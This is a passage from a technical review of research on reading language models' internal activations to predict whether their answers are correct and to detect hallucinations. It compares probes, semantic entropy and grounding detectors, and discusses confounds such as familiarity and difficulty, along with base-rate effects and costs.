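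These signals come after an intermediate answer, though before the final one. Zhang and colleagues also tried reading the activations earlier in each chunk, before its answer appeared. Accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at the end. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the best of these probes. AUROC isn't affected by this imbalance, and it also rose towards the end of the chunk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the correctness of future answers, but later chunks often recheck an earlier answer, so an apparent prediction of the next answer may partly be an evaluation of the previous one. Testing only the first chunk of each solution would avoid this problem.

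Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the reasoning early. When they stopped at the first intermediate answer scoring above 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning. With a cut-off of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. For the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe. The model therefore often keeps reasoning after it reaches an answer that the probe can identify as probably right.

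A similar signal can help choose among complete solutions. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a hidden-state reward model, a small network that uses the activations at the end of each reasoning step to rank finished solutions. Li and Zhu trained it on the generating model's own solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. On four mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat a text-only verifier in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with about 2 million parameters compared with the verifier's 55 million.

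This comparison is more demanding than most in one respect, because all the candidates answer the same problem and a verifier can't rank them well by detecting which problems are easy. The text-only verifier is very small by current standards, though, and the reward model benefits from activations that a far larger model has already computed. The result is good evidence that reusing those activations is efficient, but a large verifier that reads the text might rank the solutions better.

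### Which outcomes are settled early

Whether the outcome is settled before the model reasons depends mainly on how much reasoning can change it. When a model forecasts from supplied articles or does simple classification, its answer is often fixed by the end of the prompt. The same is probably true of factual questions, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, although it may help the model retrieve one it did.

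In mathematics and programming, the outcome is settled early mostly for problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. For the problems in between, a probe at the end of the prompt can at best estimate a success rate. A probe provides much stronger evidence about a particular attempt once the model has written an answer.

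## Do the signals track truth, or familiarity, difficulty and agreement?

A probe trained to predict correctness can estimate a model's success rate without detecting anything about truth, because it may pick up familiarity, difficulty or agreement instead. Models do better on well-known subjects and easy questions, and their right answers usually agree across samples more than their wrong ones do. The main objection to this research is that these three properties explain most of the reported signals.

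### How far familiarity alone can go

Suppose a model answers 50 questions about familiar subjects and gets 45 right, then answers 50 about unfamiliar subjects and gets 10 right. A signal gives every familiar question a score of 1 and every unfamiliar question a score of 0. The 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones make 2,475 pairs. In 1,800 of these (45 × 40), the right answer is about a familiar subject and the wrong one is about an unfamiliar subject, so the signal ranks them correctly. It ranks 50 pairs (10 × 5) the wrong way round, and the other 625 are ties, which count half:

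$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1800 + 0.5 \times 625}{2475} \approx 0.85$$

That is higher than the trivia direction scored on trivia for any of the six models tested. But every question in a group has the same score, so the AUROC within each group is 0.5. The signal can't identify the five wrong answers about familiar subjects, which are probably the ones a user is least likely to question.

Difficulty can have the same effect. Bulut points out that a predictor based only on the question gives every attempt at that question the same score, so its AUROC among those attempts is exactly 0.5. If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, difficulty alone could produce any AUROC.

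Collecting several attempts per question doesn't solve this if researchers then pool them all. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) divides the pooled score into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of pairs ranked correctly when both attempts are at the same question, $A_{\text{diff}}$ is the share when they are at different questions, and each $N$ is the number of such pairs. For the logit gap, a measure of token certainty, $A_{\text{same}}$ was 0.583 and $A_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.801. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so it showed almost no sign of how poorly the measure separated right and wrong attempts at the same question.

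### Errors that come from recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama is strongly associated with Chicago. It would recall the right answer, Honolulu, in the same way. If the name is Brenda Johnston, the model has little to recall and may just guess a city.

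The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

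They then tested how well different kinds of information separated right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
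| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Page views alone did almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors, so the probes' success there could come largely from detecting obscure people. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing, and the best probe was only moderately better.

The activations suggest why. At the person's name, they were about as large for associated errors as for right answers, but in the middle layers they were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. For right answers and associated errors, a lot of information about the person reached the final position, so the activations there varied widely from person to person. For unassociated errors, less information reached it, and the activations were more alike. A probe can learn to recognise unassociated errors because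 they cluster together, whereas associated errors are mixed in with the right answers.

Associated errors resemble right answers partly because the researchers defined them as errors that depended heavily on the name. They acknowledge this for the attention results and offer interventions on the activations as independent evidence. But the activations at the name affect the answer largely through the attention the researchers had blocked, so this evidence isn't fully independent.

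The detection results are harder to dismiss, because the probes did poorly on associated errors even when trained on 1,000 of them. Still, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 (interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations contained some information that page views and answer probability did not. That information might concern truth or only the type of fact, since the dataset covers just four types and a model could easily be worse at birth dates than at spouses.

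### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

If activations contained a general signal of correctness, a model trained to predict its own accuracy should learn to use it. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) finetuned 10 open models, each with a linear probe on its final layer, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic before answering. They tested the models on topics left out of training.

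They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They measured output consistency by how concentrated the probabilities were on any one option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and entropy $H$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A model that used consistency to predict its own accuracy would predict that it would answer this question correctly.

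Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions followed its consistency (correlation 0.94) more closely than its accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic questions with four options, its predictions followed accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, which is similar to training topics such as multiplication by two-digit numbers. When Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

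The same pattern appeared across individual questions. Predictions tended to be closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on those that didn't. The researchers compare the first case to an outside observer who has learned, as a text-only classifier does, which kinds of questions a model gets wrong. Consistency, by contrast, is a property of the model's own state and is available for any question.

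The final layer directly determines the option probabilities, so the probe might have found consistency there only because that layer is next to the output. To test this, the researchers retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. Predictions on science and medicine still followed consistency. On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy almost disappeared.

The predictions may still have been useful on new topics, because consistency is related to accuracy, and on the science and medical questions the two correlations differed by only 0.12 on average. The finetuning also changed the models, so the study shows what they learned most readily, not everything their original activations contained. But even training directly on accuracy didn't produce a signal that could be used to identify consistent errors on unfamiliar topics.

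### A detector that recognises the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an even simpler shortcut. They studied responses based on a supplied text, where a hallucination is a claim that the text doesn't support. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 52% of its answers, 46% of its summaries and 86% of its responses to structured data.

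A rule that flagged every response to structured data and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses a model's internal computations, scored 0.73 to 0.75. The version with an overall score of 0.73 scored only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. Its overall score therefore came mostly from differences between the tasks, just as the score in the familiarity example came from differences between the two groups.

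Ordinary linear probes did better within each task, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69, so the activations contained some useful information, but it didn't transfer. Five detectors fitted to RAGTruth had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.55 when Dubanowska and colleagues tested them on another set of questions about supplied texts. One of the five was Azaria and Mitchell's method for detecting true statements, which had already failed on negated sentences.

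This is good evidence that a high score on one mixed dataset doesn't establish a general hallucination signal. It is weaker evidence about questions answered from memory, because RAGTruth tests grounding rather than correctness. A probe for recalled facts might also transfer better between two sets of factual questions than these detectors did.

### Errors that a model makes with confidence

Confident errors are a harder test for any signal related to agreement. Some occur even though the model can give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put irrelevant text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model answered wrongly.

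The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the errors were classed as certain. The chat version of Mistral 7B was more overconfident than the base version. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat model's errors had one of at least 0.9.

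These errors were partly systematic. Simhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different opening text and compared which questions led to confident errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. Missing knowledge can't explain the errors, because the model had answered the same questions correctly. A probe has a reasonable chance of detecting such errors, because the right answer may still be available in the activations. The study deliberately left out cases in which the model firmly holds a false belief, which should be harder to detect from inside the model.

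*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) grouped errors by whether the model repeated them. The study asked four models factual questions and sampled three answers to each. An error was stable if most of the answers agreed and unstable otherwise. In one stable error, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the right answer was football. Two of the models were diffusion language models, which start with a blank response and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

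Disagreement between the samples separated unstable errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but it separated stable errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55. The researchers point out that much of this difference is circular, because agreement both defines the two groups and provides the score. They therefore kept the groups fixed and used other measures.

| Measure | AUROC gap between unstable and stable errors |
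|---|---|
| Disagreement between short answers | 0.35–0.46 |
| Variation in the wording of full responses | 0.13–0.29 |
| Variation in the meaning of full responses | 0.08–0.26 |
| How one diffusion model, LLaDA, filled in a single response | 0.09–0.12 |

The second and third measures compare the same three responses that defined the groups. In a stricter test on LLaDA, the researchers used nine samples to define the groups and nine others to measure variation. The gap remained on two of the three question sets, but on the third, the gap in variation in meaning nearly disappeared.

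The last measure uses the timing and confidence with which the model fills in its blanks, rather than comparing responses. The gap was statistically clear on all three question sets for LLaDA, but on only one for the other diffusion model, Dream. The measure's AUROC for stable errors was 0.60 to 0.79 across the two models, so these errors are harder but not impossible to detect. None of the measures is an activation probe, which might detect something they miss.

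Familiarity doesn't seem to explain stable errors. Darshan and colleagues tested whether a subject's popularity predicted which errors were stable, and the AUROC was 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. But associated errors were more common for popular people. The two groups of errors must therefore differ, and a model may repeat a guess about an obscure person simply because it assigns one answer a higher probability than the rest. Stability also depends on the model. Of the 347 questions that both diffusion models answered wrongly, 181 had a stable error in LLaDA and an unstable one in Dream, while only 17 had a stable error in Dream and an unstable one in LLaDA.

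A stable error isn't always a confident one. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B repeats three times that it can't determine the answer.

### Replies from transfer and text-only baselines

The trivia direction transferred to questions about cities and birth years, where it did better than a classifier trained on the text of trivia questions. This is some evidence that the direction tracks truth, but transfer alone doesn't rule out familiarity, which could help the direction on all of these questions.

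A classifier that uses activations may outperform a text-only classifier because it detects familiarity better, not because it detects correctness. A text-only classifier can estimate how famous a subject is in general, but not how much a particular model has learned about it. Activations could reflect that familiarity more accurately. To separate familiarity from correctness, researchers would need to compare facts the model knows with facts it doesn't know about the same subject.

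Some studies instead hold difficulty roughly constant. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no judgements on mathematics problems at each of five difficulty levels. The probes had the higher AUROC in all 15 combinations of model and level, by 0.02 to 0.19, so their advantage isn't limited to easy problems. However, the levels are broad dataset labels, and problems within one level can still differ in difficulty for a particular model.

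*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured a problem's difficulty by how many of three other models had solved it. Among problems with the same difficulty score, a model's stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74 for predicting correctness, so difficulty shared by several models can't explain all of the signal. The result applies to stated confidence, not activations, and the control again doesn't account for problems that are unusually easy or hard for one model.

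### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes all differences between questions, including familiarity and difficulty. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* with six diffusion models that write code. They kept only problems where at least one attempt passed the tests and at least one failed, built a correctness direction from some of these problems, and used it to rank attempts at others.

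The best AUROC within problems ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test scores they reported. Still, a probe that detected only the problem's difficulty would score 0.5.

Passing and failing programs can also differ in style, so the researchers made small changes to code, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared versions that passed with versions that failed. For one model, DiffuCoder, the AUROC was 0.67 on one set of programs and 0.69 on another. Broad differences in style are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a classifier that reads only the code would be a stronger check.

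The probe provided little information beyond the model's output. In another comparison, DiffuCoder's probe scored 0.842 and the average certainty of its token probabilities scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the log-probability of the program scored 0.703. The first comparison used only 19 problems, so either method could still have a modest advantage.

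Miglani and colleagues also steered DiffuCoder along the correctness direction. Its pass rate was 43% without steering, 39% when they steered it towards passing programs and 30% when they steered it towards failing ones. Steering towards correctness in general may not help because different programs need different repairs.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* made a similar comparison while a model was still working towards an answer. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the probe gave the right attempt the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline that used log-probabilities and question features.

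That signal may partly reflect timing. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right attempt usually took longer to state its answer. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the wrong attempt finished first, but in only 52% of the rest. It could therefore have detected that a model was about to finish too soon, which would be useful but isn't the same as recognising a wrong answer. By the rules the study's author set in advance, the overall result is unresolved.

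Even when attempts at the same problem differ only in their answers, a probe may detect whether the model judges an answer correct rather than whether it is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. The model's judgement usually matches the answer's actual correctness, so researchers can distinguish the two only where the model misjudges an answer.

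### What survives of the pre-answer signal

Comparisons between answers to the same problem provide evidence for signals that arise during or after an answer. They can't support a pre-answer signal, because that signal can at most reflect how often the model will succeed on the problem.

A pre-answer signal can therefore track difficulty without being flawed, provided it tracks difficulty for the model in question. The objection still applies if the signal measures only general difficulty or how well the model knows the subject. One test would be to take questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't, and check whether each model's activations predict its own result. Detectors that read a different model's activations are relevant here because they can't depend on the internal state of the model that answers. A second test would be to compare different facts about the same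 subject. Tamoyan and colleagues came close to this by comparing known and forgotten facts about films and footballers, but the type of fact could explain part of their result.

Current evidence suggests that pre-answer probes mainly measure how much relevant information a model can recall. This is more specific than how famous the subject is, and it identifies guesses well, but it is a poor guide to whether the recalled information is true. The evidence that probes track truth is stronger after the model has answered, because probes can then rank different answers to the same question. But these probes also depend on what the model has learned. If training has taught a model a falsehood as firmly as a fact, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

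In the recall study, about 71% of Llama's answers were wrong. If a probe removed every unassociated error and nothing else, 1,406 of the remaining 4,912 answers (29%) would still be wrong. The error rate would fall by more than half, but nearly all the remaining errors would have scores much like those of right answers.

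## How well do internal signals detect hallucinations?

A hallucination detector can be useful even if it misses some kinds of error. If many of a model's wrong answers are guesses that change from one sample to the next, measuring disagreement between samples will find them. A probe that can predict this disagreement from the model's activations may find them with less compute.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

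Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

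The semantic entropy method samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a separate language model judges that each entails the other. The simplest version of the method applies the entropy formula from the forecasting experiments to the share of answers in each group.

Suppose seven of the ten answers give G12C, in various wordings, and three give G12D. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Entropy calculated over exact wordings could reach 2.30 even if every answer gave G12C, as long as no two were worded the same way.

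The grouping sometimes wrongly separates answers that don't conflict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave only the year, 1998, in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups, which gave the three answers an entropy of 0.64.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a probe on the model's final activations 0.687. The test included errors that a model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy can't detect, so Farquhar and colleagues infer that a large share of the errors were arbitrary. But they tested models from 2023, such as Llama 2. A newer model that guesses less may make mostly consistent errors.

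### Predicting semantic entropy from a single pass

Sampling makes each answer take five to ten times as much computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to avoid this by training linear probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they saved the activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers at a higher temperature, and calculated the entropy. They didn't need the correct answers, so they could have trained the probes on any set of questions.

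The probes' AUROC for predicting high entropy was 0.7 to 0.95 at the end of the answer, depending on the model and dataset. It was only slightly lower at the last token of the prompt, so much of the disagreement between answers is predictable before the model writes any of them.

Some of this success has a trivial explanation. One dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different answers, and a probe on Llama 2 7B could do well just by detecting them. In an experiment that provides better evidence, the researchers gave the same model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

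Kossen and colleagues also compared how well these entropy probes and ordinary correctness probes detect wrong answers. On the kinds of questions used in training, the average difference was less than 3 points in either direction. On new kinds, the entropy probes did better by 2 to 11 points. The researchers suggest that entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts. In finetuning experiments by Yax and colleagues, predictions of accuracy on unfamiliar topics mostly followed consistency, which fits this explanation.

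On new tasks, the probes approached the accuracy of full semantic entropy but didn't match it. Like semantic entropy, they also miss errors that the model makes confidently.

### Flagging invented names, dates and citations

Long answers often mix true and false details in the same sentence, so a single score for the whole answer isn't much help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues instead scored each token as the model wrote it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

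The researchers labeled the training data by having Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, pick out the entities in each answer and check them. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

They then trained a linear probe near the end of the network to give each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented entity. An entity's score is that of its most suspicious token:

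$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

An error may occupy only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so the probe shouldn't have to assign a high score to "born". A second version of the detector was trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters can improve detection, but they also change the activations, so results from this version don't show what the original model contained.

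The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Errors caught" is the share of invented entities that a method flags when it also flags 10% of the genuine ones.

| Method | AUROC, long factual answers | Errors caught, long factual answers | AUROC, long medical answers | AUROC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
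| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage is clearest in long answers, where a model can be uncertain about what to mention next without being uncertain about the facts. The researchers also had to adapt semantic entropy, which wasn't designed for long answers. On trivia, token entropy scored 0.94 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, above the linear probe's 0.92.

The labelling may also make the probes look more accurate than they are. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as invented if the web search found too little information about it. Real but obscure names could therefore be mislabelled in both the training and test data, and a probe that detects obscurity would be scored as correct for flagging them.

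Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Trivia answers are much cheaper to label, but they aren't a good substitute for long answers in training.

The researchers also used the adapter version to stop Llama 70B mid-answer and replace the answer with an abstention. On SimpleQA, the unmonitored model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the probe's threshold raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The method also has trouble with false relationships between real things, such as a real book attributed to the wrong real author, because the answer contains no invented entity to flag.

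### Answers that must match a supplied text

Many systems retrieve documents and have the model answer from them. The documents may be wrong or irrelevant, and the model may add claims they don't support.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations at the first output token to predict whether its answer would be correct. For questions with no accompanying document, the predictions were about 75% accurate. On trivia, accuracy averaged 74% across six models, only 11 percentage points above the 63% achieved by always predicting the more common outcome.

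They then gave the models one of three documents: a correct one, a copy in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, or an irrelevant one. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of trivia questions correctly with no document, 89% with the correct one, 36% with the altered one and 58% with the irrelevant one.

To judge a document $C$ for a question $Q$, they combined two internal measures:

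$$\Psi(Q,C) = \text{ECS}(Q,C) - \lambda\,\text{PKS}(Q,C)$$

ECS measures how closely the output's activations resemble those of the parts of the document that receive the most attention. PKS measures how much the small per-token networks change the model's predictions, which roughly indicates how much the model draws on stored knowledge. The constant $\lambda$ puts the two on the same scale.

Averaged over four models, this internal score was higher for the correct document than for the altered one on 79% of questions, while the models' stated confidence was higher for the correct document on only about 20%. The comparison favours the internal score because stated confidence probably produces many ties. A tie counts as a failure, even though a model that reports 95 for both documents hasn't preferred the wrong one. Against irrelevant documents, the internal score was higher for the correct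 document on 84% of questions, and stated confidence was higher on 79% with the better of two ways of asking for it.

These results concern whether a document helps the model answer correctly, and not whether the answer is grounded in it.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested whether a probe can detect if a response is grounded in its source text. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data. Earlier detectors had mostly learned to recognise which of these tasks a response came from, rather than whether it was grounded. The probe uses activations from a second model, the observer, instead of the model that wrote the response. The observer reads the source text, the question and the finished response, and generates no text. The researchers average its middle-layer activations over the response's tokens, reduce them to 512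 numbers and fit a logistic regression.

The probes were trained on 15,090 responses with human labels and tested on 2,700 others, written by six models including GPT-4. Their AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer model to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

Mixing responses from the six models makes the task easier because a probe can score higher by recognising which model wrote a response. Unsupported claims appeared in 9% of GPT-4's responses and 56% of Mistral 7B's. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each model's responses and averaged the results, the largest observer's score fell from 0.894 to 0.857. Recognising the type of task doesn't explain the remaining performance, because within tasks the probes still scored 0.86 to 0.88 on structured data, 0.86 to 0.87 on questions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. The linear probes that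 Dubanowska and colleagues tested on responses from one model, Llama 2 7B, scored only 0.64 to 0.69.

Asking the observers whether a response contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. The researchers tried only one prompt, so better wording might raise these scores. A conventional detector, finetuned to mark unsupported passages, scored 0.864. Averaging its score with the largest observer's raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the two seem to make partly different mistakes.

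Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries.

### Detection without self-knowledge

An observer can detect unsupported claims without access to the internal state of the model that wrote the response, because the source text and the response contain all the information it needs. A good grounding detector is therefore not evidence that a model can tell when its own answer is wrong.

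When a model answers from memory, there is no source text to compare the answer with, so it is less obvious that a different model could detect its hallucinations. But Obeso and colleagues had each of their five models read answers written by the other four, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own answers. Larger models were better detectors whichever model had written the text, although their adapters were also larger. These results suggest that detection depends more on what the reading model has learned about the world than on access to the writing model's internal state. Models trained on similar text may also have seen little about the same names, which could help one model detect another's errors.

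An observer model that sees only the text can also be a strong baseline. To show that a model has private information about its own errors, researchers would need a probe on its activations to beat a probe on an equally capable observer. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Whether the information is private hardly matters to someone who only wants to catch errors, and an observer also works on models whose activations aren't available.

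### When the benchmark supplies the answers

Some evaluations make probes look far better than sampling for reasons mostly unrelated to either method. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared the two on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, and no sampling method exceeded 0.541.

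The benchmark supplied a true answer and a false one for each prompt, so the models were scored on answers they hadn't written. The probe used the activations for each answer. The sampling methods used only the prompt and measured how much the model's own answers varied, so they could not give the true and false answers different scores.

Suppose the disagreement is 0.2 on one question and 0.9 on another, and each question's true and false answers both get that question's score. If we pair each true answer with each false one, the false answer scores higher in one of the four pairs, the true answer scores higher in another, and the other two are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1 + 2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.5, however well disagreement predicts the model's own errors.

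Aiersilan explains this mismatch and expects sampling to do better when models write the answers. Models wrote the answers in the trivia experiment by Obeso and colleagues, and there semantic entropy scored 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the linear probe scored 0.92.

The probes' scores may also be too high. The perfect scores came from 400 statements about only 78 facts. Aiersilan split the statements into training and test sets by label, not by fact, so many facts almost certainly appeared in both. On HaluEval, where probes scored at least 0.997, the spread of attention in the first layer alone scored 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on supporting evidence in the prompt. But a model has done very little processing by the first layer, and the false answers were machine-written, so differences in length or style could also explain the result.

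### Confident errors in financial questions

A fairer comparison uses answers that the tested models wrote themselves. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models to calculate figures from company filings, such as the percentage change in revenue. About 6,100 questions came from the main dataset, FinQA. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

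The table shows how well different measures separated correct from incorrect answers within this confident group. The output measures are token log-probabilities and P(True). The post-answer probe averages activations over the written reasoning and the final number.

| Model | Best output measure | Output measures combined | Pre-answer probe | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
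| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

Activations contain information about confident errors that the output measures miss. The probes' advantage was largest for calculation mistakes and wrong signs. When the model chose the right figures but calculated the wrong result, the probes scored 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output measures.

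Most of the advantage was present before the model wrote anything, so it may come from recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. One of Wang's controls supports this reading. A probe on a randomly initialised network still had an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot covering all answers. The network had learned nothing about language or finance, so the probe could only have used surface features of the text. Wang recommends comparing probe scores with about 0.63 instead of 0.5, which makes Llama's 0.70 look modest. The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained them on one financial dataset and tested them on the other. Wang didn't test a text-only classifier.

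Even a modest signal can help reviewers choose which answers to check. If they checked 20% of Qwen's answers, choosing them by probe score would catch 45% of its errors, compared with 37% for P(True) and 20% for a random choice. For Llama, the probe would catch 38%, no more than the combined output measures.

### How many flags are right

The usefulness of a warning depends on how common errors are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

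| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 40/135, or 30% |
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 240/310, or 77% |

In general, if $r$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $t$ the share of wrong answers the detector catches and $f$ the share of good answers it wrongly flags, then

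$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

The detector is equally good in both rows of the table, but when only 5% of answers are wrong, more than two thirds of its warnings are false alarms. The detector therefore becomes less useful as models make fewer errors, unless it also flags a smaller share of correct answers.

The grounding probes show this effect. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of errors caught. The largest observer's F1 was 0.763 across all responses, 35% of which contained unsupported claims. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which had error rates of about 10%, its F1 was about 0.40. Part of that drop came from poorer ranking, since the AUROC for these two models was 0.81 to 0.82. But a lower error rate alone can cause a drop this large. In the example above, F1 falls from 0.79 to 0.43 with no change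 in the detector.

False alarms are more noticeable in long answers. The best probe for Llama 70B flags 10% of genuine entities when its threshold is set to catch 72% of invented ones. An answer with 40 genuine names and dates would contain about four false flags on average. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more invented entities. Thresholds also need resetting when the error rate changes, because one chosen on error-prone models will usually flag too much of a better model's output.

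### Cost, access and use in practice

The methods differ in what they cost for each answer and in what they need from the model.

| Method | Extra work per answer | Access needed | Needs labelled errors for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities | No |
| P(True) | One more pass through the model | Token probabilities | No |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus grouping | Text only | No |
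| Semantic entropy probe | Almost none | Activations | No |
| Correctness probe | Almost none | Activations | Yes |
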